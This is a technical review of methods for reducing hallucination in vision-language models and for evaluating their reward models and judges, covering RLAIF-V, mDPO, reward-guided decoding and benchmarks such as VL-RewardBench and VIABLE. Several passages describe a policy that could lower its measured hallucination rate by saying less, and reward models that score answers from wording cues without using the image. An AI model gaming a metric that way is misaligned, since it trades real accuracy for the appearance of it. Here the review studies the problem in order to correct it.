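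In tests by Yu and colleagues, scoring an answer by the number of claims judged wrong worked better than scoring it by their share. Using the share lowered agreement with human judgements from 96.7 to 83.3 per cent, and after training, people found hallucinations in 53.4 per cent of answers instead of 41.8. But the hallucination rate also favours answers that say less, because a single error counts as a failure, so it cannot show whether useful content disappeared.

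RLAIF-V's filter for short answers offers some protection, but an answer can become less informative without getting shorter. Opinions do not count as claims, so a policy could replace facts with general commentary without penalty. M-HalDetect's first reward model had the same weakness.

A better check is coverage, the share of an image's annotated objects that an answer mentions. AMBER, a benchmark of about 1,000 images, measures both coverage and hallucination. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures showing that RLAIF-V lowered the share of answers with an invented object from 36.4 to 16.0 per cent, while coverage fell only slightly, from 51.0 to 50.2 per cent. RLAIF-V therefore seems to have reduced object errors without making answers mention many fewer objects. Coverage does not measure whether the answers still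 gave details such as colours or the text on signs.

Other methods lost more coverage, which is the share of an image's objects that the answers mention. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) replaced the labeller with an object detector and preferred the answer with the smaller share of undetected objects. With β at 0.2, the share of LLaVA 1.5's answers that contained an invented object fell from 35.0 to 14.7 per cent, but coverage fell from 51.7 to 46.6 per cent. With β at 0.5, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the figures were 18.4 and 48.7 per cent. REVERSE, a rival method in their comparison, reduced answers with invented objects to 10.2 per cent, but its coverage was only 26.9 per cent.

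### Errors the labeller cannot see

A labeller that mistakes a shadow for a dog will not penalise an answer that invents a dog, and one that overlooks a real bicycle will give a worse score to an answer that mentions the bicycle. The comparison of labellers is consistent with this. With the smaller labeller, 33.0 per cent of answers contained an invented object, compared with 20.6 per cent with the larger one.

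Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were in an image and how many there were. For evaluation on RefoMB, they therefore had people correct and extend written descriptions of the images, about 700 words each, and gave these to GPT-4 as text. They did not take this precaution with the training labels.

High agreement with people does not rule out shared errors, because people overlook things too. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 65 volunteers check statements about images, with 20 seconds for each. The researchers classed false statements as obvious if people readily caught them, and as elusive if people often missed them or needed longer to judge. Calling a cloudy sky "clear" is easy to catch, while calling a boat "wooden" is harder to catch if its material is difficult to make out. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from 2025, correctly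 answered 66 per cent of the questions about obvious errors but only 38 per cent of those about elusive ones.

Pang and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning against reference answers, which raised these figures to 83 and 59 per cent. When they increased the penalty for errors that people find hard to spot, accuracy on those errors rose to 65 per cent and stayed at 83 on the obvious ones. This training used checked answers instead of AI feedback, so it avoided a labeller's perception errors, but it needs a reference answer for every question.

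The OmniLMM run shows that a model labelling its own answers can recognise many of its mistakes. Writing a long description gives the model many opportunities to add a plausible dog that isn't in the image, whereas the question "Is there a dog?" directs it to one detail. People still found hallucinations in more than a third of its answers. It is unclear how many of these were errors the model could not recognise, because there was no run in which a stronger model labelled the same answers.

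Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA 1.5 7B's labels for its own text matched AMBER's evaluation tool in 87.4 per cent of 3,407 cases. If errors were independent, a model with this accuracy would label every claim in a ten-claim answer correctly only about a quarter of the time. Other models did worse. InstructBLIP was poor at detecting its own hallucinations, and a reward model built from LLaVA-NeXT 7B's own labels brought little improvement, although LLaVA-NeXT is newer than LLaVA 1.5.

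Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the effect of a single labeller's errors. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) has the policy correct its own answers and uses several open models to verify them. Using several verifiers should remove errors that only one model makes, but not those they all share. GPT-4o preferred the corrected version in the great majority of 500 sampled pairs. The *OmniHallu* verifier, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can abstain, in which case a group of specialised models checks the claim. Its training penalises confident verdicts on claims where the specialised models disagree. A verifier should abstain on a claim like the inscription on the bench, at 0.44 against 0.52.

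### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

RLAIF-V scores parts of an answer but trains on the whole. Newer methods use scores for the parts during writing and leave the VLM itself unchanged. In Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, the VLM proposes up to 30 versions of the next sentence. Two scorers rate the description so far with each version added, the best version stays, and the process repeats until the description is complete. The combined score is

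s = w · r_hal + (1 − w) · r_rec

Here r_hal comes from a reward model trained to prefer answers without hallucinations, and r_rec estimates the share of objects found by a detector that the text mentions. The user sets w between 0 and 1. A person with impaired vision might want a high w, to avoid being told about things that are not there, while someone producing captions as training data might accept more errors to get more detail.

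The table shows the results for LLaVA 1.5 on COCO images.

| Setting | Invented objects, as a share of all mentioned | Objects in the image that the caption mentions |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

At w = 0.25, the share of invented objects was about half what it was without guidance, and the captions still mentioned as many real objects. Rewarding coverage alone produced more hallucination than using no guidance. With this setting, the caption for one photograph of an otter included a boat that was not there. Guidance with 30 candidates per sentence also increased the time per caption from 1.4 seconds to about 15.

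The reward model behind r_hal was trained on pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and POVID, among others. When Mañas and colleagues added 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, the share of invented objects at w = 0.5 rose from 5.3 to 7.8 per cent. They do not identify the cause. Some labels may be wrong, or the problem may be that their training pushes the score of every preferred answer towards 1, even though a preferred answer in RLAIF-V only has fewer errors than the rejected one. Training would push Answer A's score towards 1 despite its invented inscription.

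Zhang and colleagues' method, phase-wise self-reward decoding, works on shorter pieces. They divided LLaVA 1.5's captions into phrases at punctuation marks and conjunctions, and found that hallucinations were most frequent at the start of each phrase. They then had the VLM judge its own phrases and trained a small image-text matching model on these judgements, giving less weight to uncertain ones. This model scores each phrase as the VLM writes. If the score is too low, the method tries other first words, and then penalises words that the VLM would also favour if the image were distorted.

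On AMBER, this lowered the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's answers with an invented object from 36.4 to 20.1 per cent, and coverage from 51.0 to 48.2 per cent. Of all the objects mentioned, 3.9 per cent were invented, compared with 6.1 per cent when the intervention began later in the phrase, which supports the idea that the first words matter most. Coverage rose for InstructBLIP and the 13B version of LLaVA 1.5, but fell from 55.8 to 45.3 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a considerable loss that Zhang and colleagues describe as slight.

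Researchers still use the RLAIF-V data. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on it, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But many of the comparisons use LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinates a great deal, and improvements on it may overstate how much the methods help newer VLMs. Mañas and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 Vision, whose developers had already used preference data about visual grounding. Without guidance, 5.8 per cent of the objects it mentioned were invented. Full weight on r_hal lowered this to 4.4 per cent, a reduction of about a quarter, compared with a 70 per cent reduction for LLaVA 1.5.

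## Reward models that learn to score without the image

VLFeedback gets its labels from GPT-4V's ratings, POVID from errors that GPT-4V inserted, and RLHF-V from human corrections. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues found that a reward model trained on any one of the three hardly needed the image to recognise the preferred answer.

### Accuracy with and without images

The reward models were built from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM whose vision encoder was kept fixed during training. For each dataset, one reward model was trained with images and one without, and each was tested both with and without images. The test questions, 1,000 for VLFeedback and 400 for each of the other datasets, used images that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

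| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with images | with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | |
| without | without | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 points |
| without | with images | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 points |
| with images | without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 points |

The second row shows that the datasets contain text-only shortcuts, since a model that never received an image still picked the preferred answer in at least 85 per cent of pairs. The last row shows that models trained with images had learned such shortcuts too. Their accuracy fell by only 2.8 points when the images were missing, although guessing would have given 50 per cent.

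Such a reward model looks good as long as the test pairs come from the dataset it was trained on. The next table shows the results when Li and colleagues tested each model on all three datasets, with images throughout.

| Trained on | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy was 91.4 per cent on familiar data and 68.1 per cent on the other datasets. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Amirloo and colleagues had found even worse transfer between these two datasets, with accuracy far below 50 per cent in both directions. They used a different VLM, so the size of the failure seems to vary with the model.

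The amount of training data explains little of this. When trained on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 instructions, the reward model averaged 78.8 per cent on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3 per cent when trained on the full set. When trained on 16,000 instructions from POVID, it averaged 53.9 per cent.

### Shortcut-failure degradation

Accuracy can fall on a new dataset for many reasons, such as unfamiliar questions. To find out how far text-only shortcuts were responsible, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called shortcut-failure degradation:

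1. Train a reward model on one dataset with images.
2. Train a text-only twin, which starts from the same weights and learns from the same pairs without the images.
3. Let the twin score the pairs of a different dataset, and divide them into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
4. Measure the full model's accuracy on each part. The difference is the shortcut-failure degradation.

Suppose the twin gets 200 of 400 pairs right. If the full model gets 180 of those pairs and 100 of the other 200 right, its accuracy falls from 90 per cent on the pairs the twin gets right to 50 per cent on the rest, a degradation of 40 points. Its overall accuracy of 70 per cent would not show this difference.

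Across the six combinations of training and test data, the degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The full models therefore tended to fail on the same pairs as models that never received an image. Part of the degradation could arise without a shortcut, because a pair with a wrong label would count as an error for both models. It is hard to say how much of the 39.5 points this explains without the same measurement for a scorer known to use the image.

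### Cues other than length

Answer length is the most obvious shortcut. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8 per cent of RLHF-V's training pairs and 59.8 per cent of VLFeedback's, but only 31.5 per cent of POVID's. A reward model that learns from RLHF-V to favour long answers will therefore often be wrong on POVID.

But length cannot explain text-only accuracy of 85 to 99.5 per cent. When Li and colleagues removed test pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, the text-only models became only slightly less accurate, so they must have learned other cues.

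One such cue in POVID is unrequested detail, which GPT-4V often added when it inserted errors. If a question asks what colour a bus is and one answer also mentions people waiting beside it, that answer is probably the rejected one, whether or not the photograph shows any people. A reward model can learn to mark down unrequested details and almost never be wrong on POVID. When Li and colleagues slightly changed both answers in one such pair, neither the full model nor its twin scored the correct answer higher. This single constructed example illustrates the shortcut but does not show how common it is.

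Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to score without the image, even when it is available, because an image contains so much detail that the relevant part is harder to learn from than a pattern in the wording. They tested this by dividing each image into more parts to give the model finer visual detail. Accuracy on unfamiliar data mostly improved, but the degradation hardly fell when they went from 6 parts to 12. Larger models did not solve the problem either, and at every size they tried, models trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V. The models' limited ability to see detail is therefore at most part of the cause.

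### Giving more weight to pairs the twin gets wrong

Cleaning the data would require somebody to find every shortcut first. Li and colleagues instead train the reward model and its text-only twin side by side, and use the twin's errors to decide how much each pair counts. If L_full and L_text are the two models' Bradley-Terry losses on a pair, then

w = L_text / (L_full + L_text)

loss = average of w · L_full

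At the start, both models score the two answers equally, so both losses are 0.69 and w is 0.5. Later, the twin may detect an inserted detail and score the preferred answer 3 points higher, which gives L_text = 0.05. If the full model scores it 1 point higher, L_full is 0.31 and w is about 0.14. In another pair, the wording may lead the twin to score the rejected answer 2 points higher. L_text is then 2.13 and, with the same L_full, w is 0.87, so this pair counts more than six times as much as the first.

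Li and colleagues also relate the weight to information theory. If the losses match the real uncertainty about which answer is better, then w ≈ 1 / (2 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the uncertainty remaining after the text is known that the image removes. The weight is 1/2 when the image removes none of this uncertainty and 1 when it removes all of it. Developers can discard the twin after training, so scoring an answer takes no more computation than before.

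This method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4 to 90.2. The degradation shrank in all six combinations. The 2B and 4B models gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data, compared with 10.4 for the 8B model.

Li and colleagues then used the reward models to choose among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. GPT-4o graded the chosen answers on the benchmarks MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench, and a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader also receives the image. MM-Vet covers skills such as recognition and reading text.

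| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine results. Without it, selection sometimes made answers worse than no selection, as with RLHF-V on MM-Vet and POVID on LLaVA-Bench. On MMHal-Bench, the only one of the three benchmarks focused on hallucination, the improvement was clear for POVID but only 0.04 for VLFeedback and 0.06 for RLHF-V. The standard reward models had already raised the MMHal-Bench score, so even a scorer that relies heavily on wording can be of some use.

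The formula gives more weight to pairs that the twin gets wrong, which may include mislabelled pairs as well as those that need the image. If the wording reveals almost every answer, as in POVID, few pairs remain from which the model could learn to use anything but the wording. Even after reweighting, the reward models were wrong on more than a fifth of unfamiliar pairs.

### DPO can neglect the image too

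DPO has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same pairs. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the policy's preference between two answers into a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the image:

log π(y⁺ | I, x) − log π(y⁻ | I, x) = [ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) ] + [ g(y⁺) − g(y⁻) ]

Here g(y) = log π(y | I, x) − log π(y | x) is the amount by which the image raises the log-probability of an answer y. DPO increases the left-hand side and can do so through the first bracket alone, by making one kind of wording more probable for every image.

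Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, had already found signs of this. They trained Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from the first version of VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images scored as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better. However, ordinary DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that the images could have explained. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, ordinary DPO increased the share of answers with a hallucination from 57 to 65 per cent.

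How much training images matter also depends on the task. *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a 2026 reinforcement learning study, replaced the images with grey canvases. Training this way still produced much of the gain on geometry problems, but essentially none of the gain on another task.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. Write I⁻ for a changed version of the image, and

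h(I, y) = β log[ π(y | I, x) / π_ref(y | I, x) ]

for the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to an answer. The three terms, which mDPO adds together, are

answer loss = −log σ( h(I, y⁺) − h(I, y⁻) )

image loss = −log σ( h(I, y⁺) − h(I⁻, y⁺) )

anchor loss = −log σ( h(I, y⁺) − δ )

The answer loss is ordinary DPO. The image loss keeps the question and the answer and changes only the image, so it trains the policy to give the answer a higher probability with the original image than with the changed one. Any part of h that depends only on the text cancels, so a preference for certain wording cannot lower this loss. The anchor loss is included because DPO only widens the gap between two answers, and can do this while making both less probable. With δ = 0, the anchor loss encourages the policy to give the preferred answer a higher probability than the reference model does.

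| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with an invented object | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | none | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | none | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

The image loss contributed most. Without it, 40.3 per cent of Bunny's answers contained an invented object, compared with 34.3 per cent without the anchor. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. However, MMHal-Bench has only twelve such questions, and Bunny's score on questions about attributes fell slightly. The share of objects in the images that Bunny mentioned also fell by 8 percentage points after training,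 though Wang and colleagues call this loss of coverage minor.

### Choosing the rejected image

The usefulness of the image loss depends on how the image is changed. Wang and colleagues got the best results with a random crop of less than 20 per cent of the original. When they used an unrelated photograph instead, 40.7 per cent of Bunny's answers contained an invented object, about the same share as without the image loss. An unrelated photograph differs so much from the original that the policy can reject it without using any of the detail.

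Feng and colleagues alter the image more carefully. They make 30 copies, each with a random 9 per cent masked, and keep the one that CLIP, a model for comparing images and text, rates as least similar to the original, so the mask should cover something important. With these images, 10.3 per cent of LLaVA 1.5 7B's answers on AMBER contained a hallucination, compared with 11.3 per cent with random crops and 12.3 per cent with entirely black images. Coverage fell from 51.0 to 46.7 per cent, so some of the improvement over the original model probably came from describing less of the image.

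A policy might also learn to recognise masks and crops as signs of a bad image. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, a 2026 pathology paper, avoids this by using a second real tissue slide with the opposite finding, which has no artificial damage that could give the answer away. Finding such a slide requires verified labels. The paper also notes that with ordinary DPO, "the loss can fall without reading the tissue", because the question alone may make one diagnosis more likely.

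Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, use several rejected images at once. Their method, MISP-DPO, selects three photographs from COCO that differ from the original in different ways, such as in objects, colours or layout. To find these differences, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complex data down into a small number of active features. The image loss becomes

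−log [ e^h(I) / ( e^h(I) + e^h(I₁) + e^h(I₂) + e^h(I₃) ) ]

where h(I) is short for h(I, y⁺) and I₁ to I₃ are the rejected images. With only one rejected image, this is the same as mDPO's image loss. Three worked best, and five lowered the results on one benchmark.

They trained three VLMs on the enlarged RLHF-V dataset and compared the methods by their average relative improvement over nine measures.

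| Method | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +21.1% | +13.1% | +3.9% |
| mDPO | +0.2% | +10.5% | −1.2% |
| MISP-DPO | +30.1% | +19.9% | +5.4% |

In this comparison, mDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on every model, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. The training data may be one reason, because RLHF-V's corrected pairs already focus DPO on the words that were wrong. mDPO's rejected image is also described as coming from a diffusion model, an image generator, whereas Wang and colleagues got their best results with cropped images. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO and MISP-DPO both reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 18.1 to 11.5 per cent. The case for an image loss is therefore weaker for this newer model than for LLaVA 1.5.

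### Tests from 2026

Feng and colleagues removed the key content from copies of 200 images, then compared LLaVA's internal representations of the originals and the copies. The two sets largely overlapped both before and after DPO, so ordinary DPO had done little to make the model distinguish an image that supports an answer from one that does not.

A similar problem occurs with text. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B a helpful caption along with the image. After DPO, removing the caption hardly changed how strongly the models preferred the accurate answer. A model that reads the image well would not need the caption, so this result alone does not show that the models neglected evidence. But models whose preference depended more on the caption also hallucinated less. After training for this dependence, Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate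 on Object HalBench fell by 36 per cent in relative terms.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, also from 2026, examined which source Qwen2.5-VL-7B follows when an image and a text conflict. Before DPO, the model favoured whichever came last. DPO slightly weakened this preference when the image came last and strengthened it when the text did.

The most recent evidence on reward models comes from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). It left the vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, unchanged and trained only a small scoring layer on the model's internal features. The preferred answer in each pair is a caption from an existing dataset. The rejected answer is usually an altered copy of that caption, for example with a red fence changed to blue. The two texts then have the same author and style, and in two thirds of the pairs they have the same length.

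Another scorer was trained to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. It was right on only 36 per cent of pairs in a general benchmark. When it selected from 16 captions, it chose ones with invented objects more often than random selection did. It had learned to recognise human writing, which did not help it compare two answers written by models.

The edited captions did not remove every shortcut. On a part of the benchmark where length largely determines the result, the 2B scorer favoured shorter answers and was right in 99.8 per cent of cases, while the 8B scorer favoured longer ones and was right in 18.7 per cent. The scorers might also detect some edits because the new wording is less plausible, and testing them without images would show how often. The 2B scorer was not simply detecting edits, however, since it preferred the original only 51 per cent of the time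 when an edit left the caption true.

The same work suggests that RLAIF-V's pairs contain fewer shortcuts than the older datasets. A fully fine-tuned 2B reward model reached 64 per cent accuracy on held-out RLAIF-V pairs, while the larger InternVL2 models reached 87 to 100 per cent on their own datasets. Both answers in an RLAIF-V pair come from the same model, so their style reveals little about which is preferred, but noisy labels would also lower accuracy.

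Two scorers trained on different subsets of the edited captions did almost equally well on the general benchmark's main categories, with 59.7 and 60.3 per cent. On pairs that test for hallucination, one reached 72.0 per cent and the other 78.4.

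## VL-RewardBench and its successors: testing reward models on hallucinated answers

The hallucination pairs in that last comparison come from *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, November 2024), which tests how well reward models and judges compare answers about images. Of its 1,250 preference pairs, 183 cover general requests, 749 cover hallucination and 318 cover reasoning.

### How the team selected the pairs

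The candidates for the hallucination group were all the pairs in POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. Most such pairs are easy for a strong judge. On a random sample with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

The team therefore used four small open VLMs to find hard pairs. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order. The team kept a pair only if every model chose the wrong answer in most of its attempts, which left 3,785 pairs for the hallucination and general groups. Three authors then checked the labels, and two others reviewed the result. They removed pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were wrong, and pairs of correct answers that differed only in style. They also removed poor images and questions that required expert knowledge. Only 932 pairs remained, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were presumably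 mistakes in the original labels.

On a sample of 100 pairs, agreement between annotators averaged 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team sorted 895 pairs by type of error. In 59 per cent, the error was about whether an object was present, and in 21 per cent it was about recognising things like text, positions or faces. Errors about attributes made up 8 per cent and errors about counts 7 per cent. The benchmark therefore mainly tests for invented or overlooked objects, as CHAIR and POPE do.

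For the reasoning group, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered college-level questions and maths problems with diagrams. The team paired answers of similar length, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people verified them. The team did not use the small models to select these pairs.

### Scores of the first judges

The table gives the accuracy of some of the 16 VLMs in the original test. Each model judged every pair five times, and its majority choice counted as its answer.

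| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 34.5% | 58.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% |

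A judge can score below 50 per cent even if it usually prefers accurate answers to hallucinated ones. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models in the filter, so the hallucination group consists of pairs it had already got wrong. If the four models shared a bias, such as a preference for more detail, the filter would have kept only the pairs where that bias leads to the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception, not reasoning. The judges' error rates exceeded 67 per cent on object presence and recognition, compared with an average of 41.8 per cent on the reasoning pairs. But the perception pairs, unlike the reasoning pairs, were chosen because small models had failed on them, so the difference may largely reflect the selection. A judge may also have read the image correctly and still given the wrong verdict, as in the park example.

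Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements helped only some models. GPT-4o's average over the three groups rose from 60.3 per cent with one vote to 62.7 per cent with seven, while Qwen2-VL-72B's fell by 1.7 points between one vote and five. Voting reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. A majority of five independent votes is right 68 per cent of the time if the judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a given pair, but only 32 per cent of the time if that chance is 40 per cent.

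### Does a high score predict better answers?

The team also used six of the judges for best-of-N selection. Two VLMs wrote eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, and the judges chose among them. When GPT-4o chose, the accuracy of one VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 35.7 to 52.5 per cent. The judges' benchmark scores correlated with the gains from their choices at 0.95 for one VLM and 0.91 for the other.

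With only six judges, a correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.99. MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, and it doesn't measure hallucination in descriptions. A strong model can answer an exam question itself and pick the response that agrees. The result therefore shows that generally capable models make better selectors, but it provides little evidence about whether accuracy on the hallucination group predicts fewer invented objects.

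In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained small scoring layers on edited captions and found that the scorers' benchmark rankings did not predict their rankings in best-of-N selection. They then retrained a scorer on the policy's own answers, labelled by automatic checks. Selecting answers with this scorer lowered the CHAIR hallucination rate by 5.1 points compared with using the policy alone, but the scorer did worse on every reward benchmark than the one it replaced. It had learned to recognise one policy's errors, while the benchmarks contain answers from many models and also test other qualities. The retrained scorer was still the better choice for a developer who wants to reduce hallucination in one model.

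### What later benchmarks can reveal

Four later benchmarks ask different things of a scorer, so their scores are not comparable.

| Benchmark | Size | Task | Evidence about hallucination | A high published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs | choose the better answer | visual errors, mixed with other kinds | 85.6% (Proxy-GRM) |
| VLRMBench | 12,634 questions | mainly find wrong steps in reasoning | whether the scorer can locate an invented object or attribute | 63.4 on step tasks (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
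| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 pairs | choose the better text or image | little, as only one of four tasks concerns answers about images | 76.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| VIABLE | 312,365 samples | name the failure, or choose the better answer | which kinds of failure a judge recognises | 52.6% at naming (GPT-5.4) |

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) was designed for breadth. Its six domains are correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images, with no separate domain for hallucination. Experts labelled the longer answers and were instructed to consider only major errors and omissions, after some annotators in a pilot had questioned details such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The instructions made the labels more consistent, but as a result the benchmark provides little evidence about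 how reward models handle subtle hallucinations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro led the original test with 72 per cent. Both did much better on short answers than on long ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 87 per cent of the short questions about images but 64 per cent of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect long answer. This fits RLAIF-V's finding that models check single facts more reliably than whole answers, though the comparison is not controlled because the images and questions differ.

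One part of the safety domain resembles the question about the park's name. Each image of a person comes with a question such as whether they are rich or poor, and the correct answer is that this is unclear. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer in 95 per cent of pairs. Llama 3.2 11B did so in only 21 per cent, and in the rest it favoured a claim that the image could not support. Gemini may not do as well on questions about benches and signs, because developers train models specifically to avoid social stereotypes.

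*VLRMBench* (Ruan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can find errors in reasoning about images. GPT-4o altered some of the steps in 1,000 checked chains of reasoning, and the reward model marks each step as sound or faulty. In two of the twelve tasks, the altered steps contain hallucinations, either about which objects are present or about their attributes. The benchmark reports an F1 score out of 100, which gives extra weight to whichever kind of step is rarer.

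| Model | General errors | Same errors, confident wording | Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.8 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 23.9 |

All three models were worse at locating hallucinations than general errors, and the small model missed most of them. For the second column, Ruan and colleagues added words such as "definitely" to the faulty steps. This lowered the average score from 37.4 to 30.6 for models below 10 billion parameters, but only from 53.8 to 52.9 for models above 40 billion. Larger models therefore seem less easily misled by a confident tone.

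The team had removed questions that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer without the image. A scorer might still find the altered steps without the image, because an invented object may not fit the reasoning around it.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to models that generate images. Three of its four tasks concern generated or edited images, or mixtures of images and text. In the fourth, the scorer compares answers to visual reasoning problems. Gemini 3 Pro was right in 79.5 per cent of these pairs, GPT-5 in 70.2 and GPT-4o in 51.9, hardly better than guessing. Their averages over all four tasks were 76.3, 72.2 and 59.7 per cent. People agreed on the preferred answer more than 90 per cent of the time, partly because the team had removed pairs on which annotators disagreed.

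The reasoning task also showed a bias towards answers that look well supported. Some answers included images, such as sketches, that the model had made while working on the problem. GPT-5 picked the better answer 88 per cent of the time when only that answer contained an image, but 39 per cent of the time when only the worse answer did. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, but the difference was 18 percentage points instead of 49.

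### Judging answers for people who cannot see the image

A hallucination does most harm when the user cannot check it. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on answers for blind and partially sighted people. The questions concern videos of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote reference answers to include one or two of twelve types of failure, such as describing an object that is not there, leaving out something important, or giving a definite answer when the image is unclear. One altered answer omits a seating area and wrongly says the path is safe.

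The judge receives the video frames and may name up to two failures. When an answer contains one failure, random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 52.6 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.9, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 24.6. The two leading judges had particular trouble with omissions, contradictions, and cases where the right response was to request a clearer view. Finding a contradiction does not require an image, so poor vision cannot be the only reason for these low scores.

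Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 of the examples hardly improved its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a fixed procedure that checks for one category of failure after another and gives the judge the output of object-detection and depth-estimation tools. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.8 per cent with the full procedure, 25.9 without the tools and 21.1 with the tools but without the step-by-step checks, so the checks helped more than the tools. The full procedure takes between 64 and 124 seconds per answer, compared with 13.5 for an ordinary verdict, which would make it slow to use in reinforcement learning.

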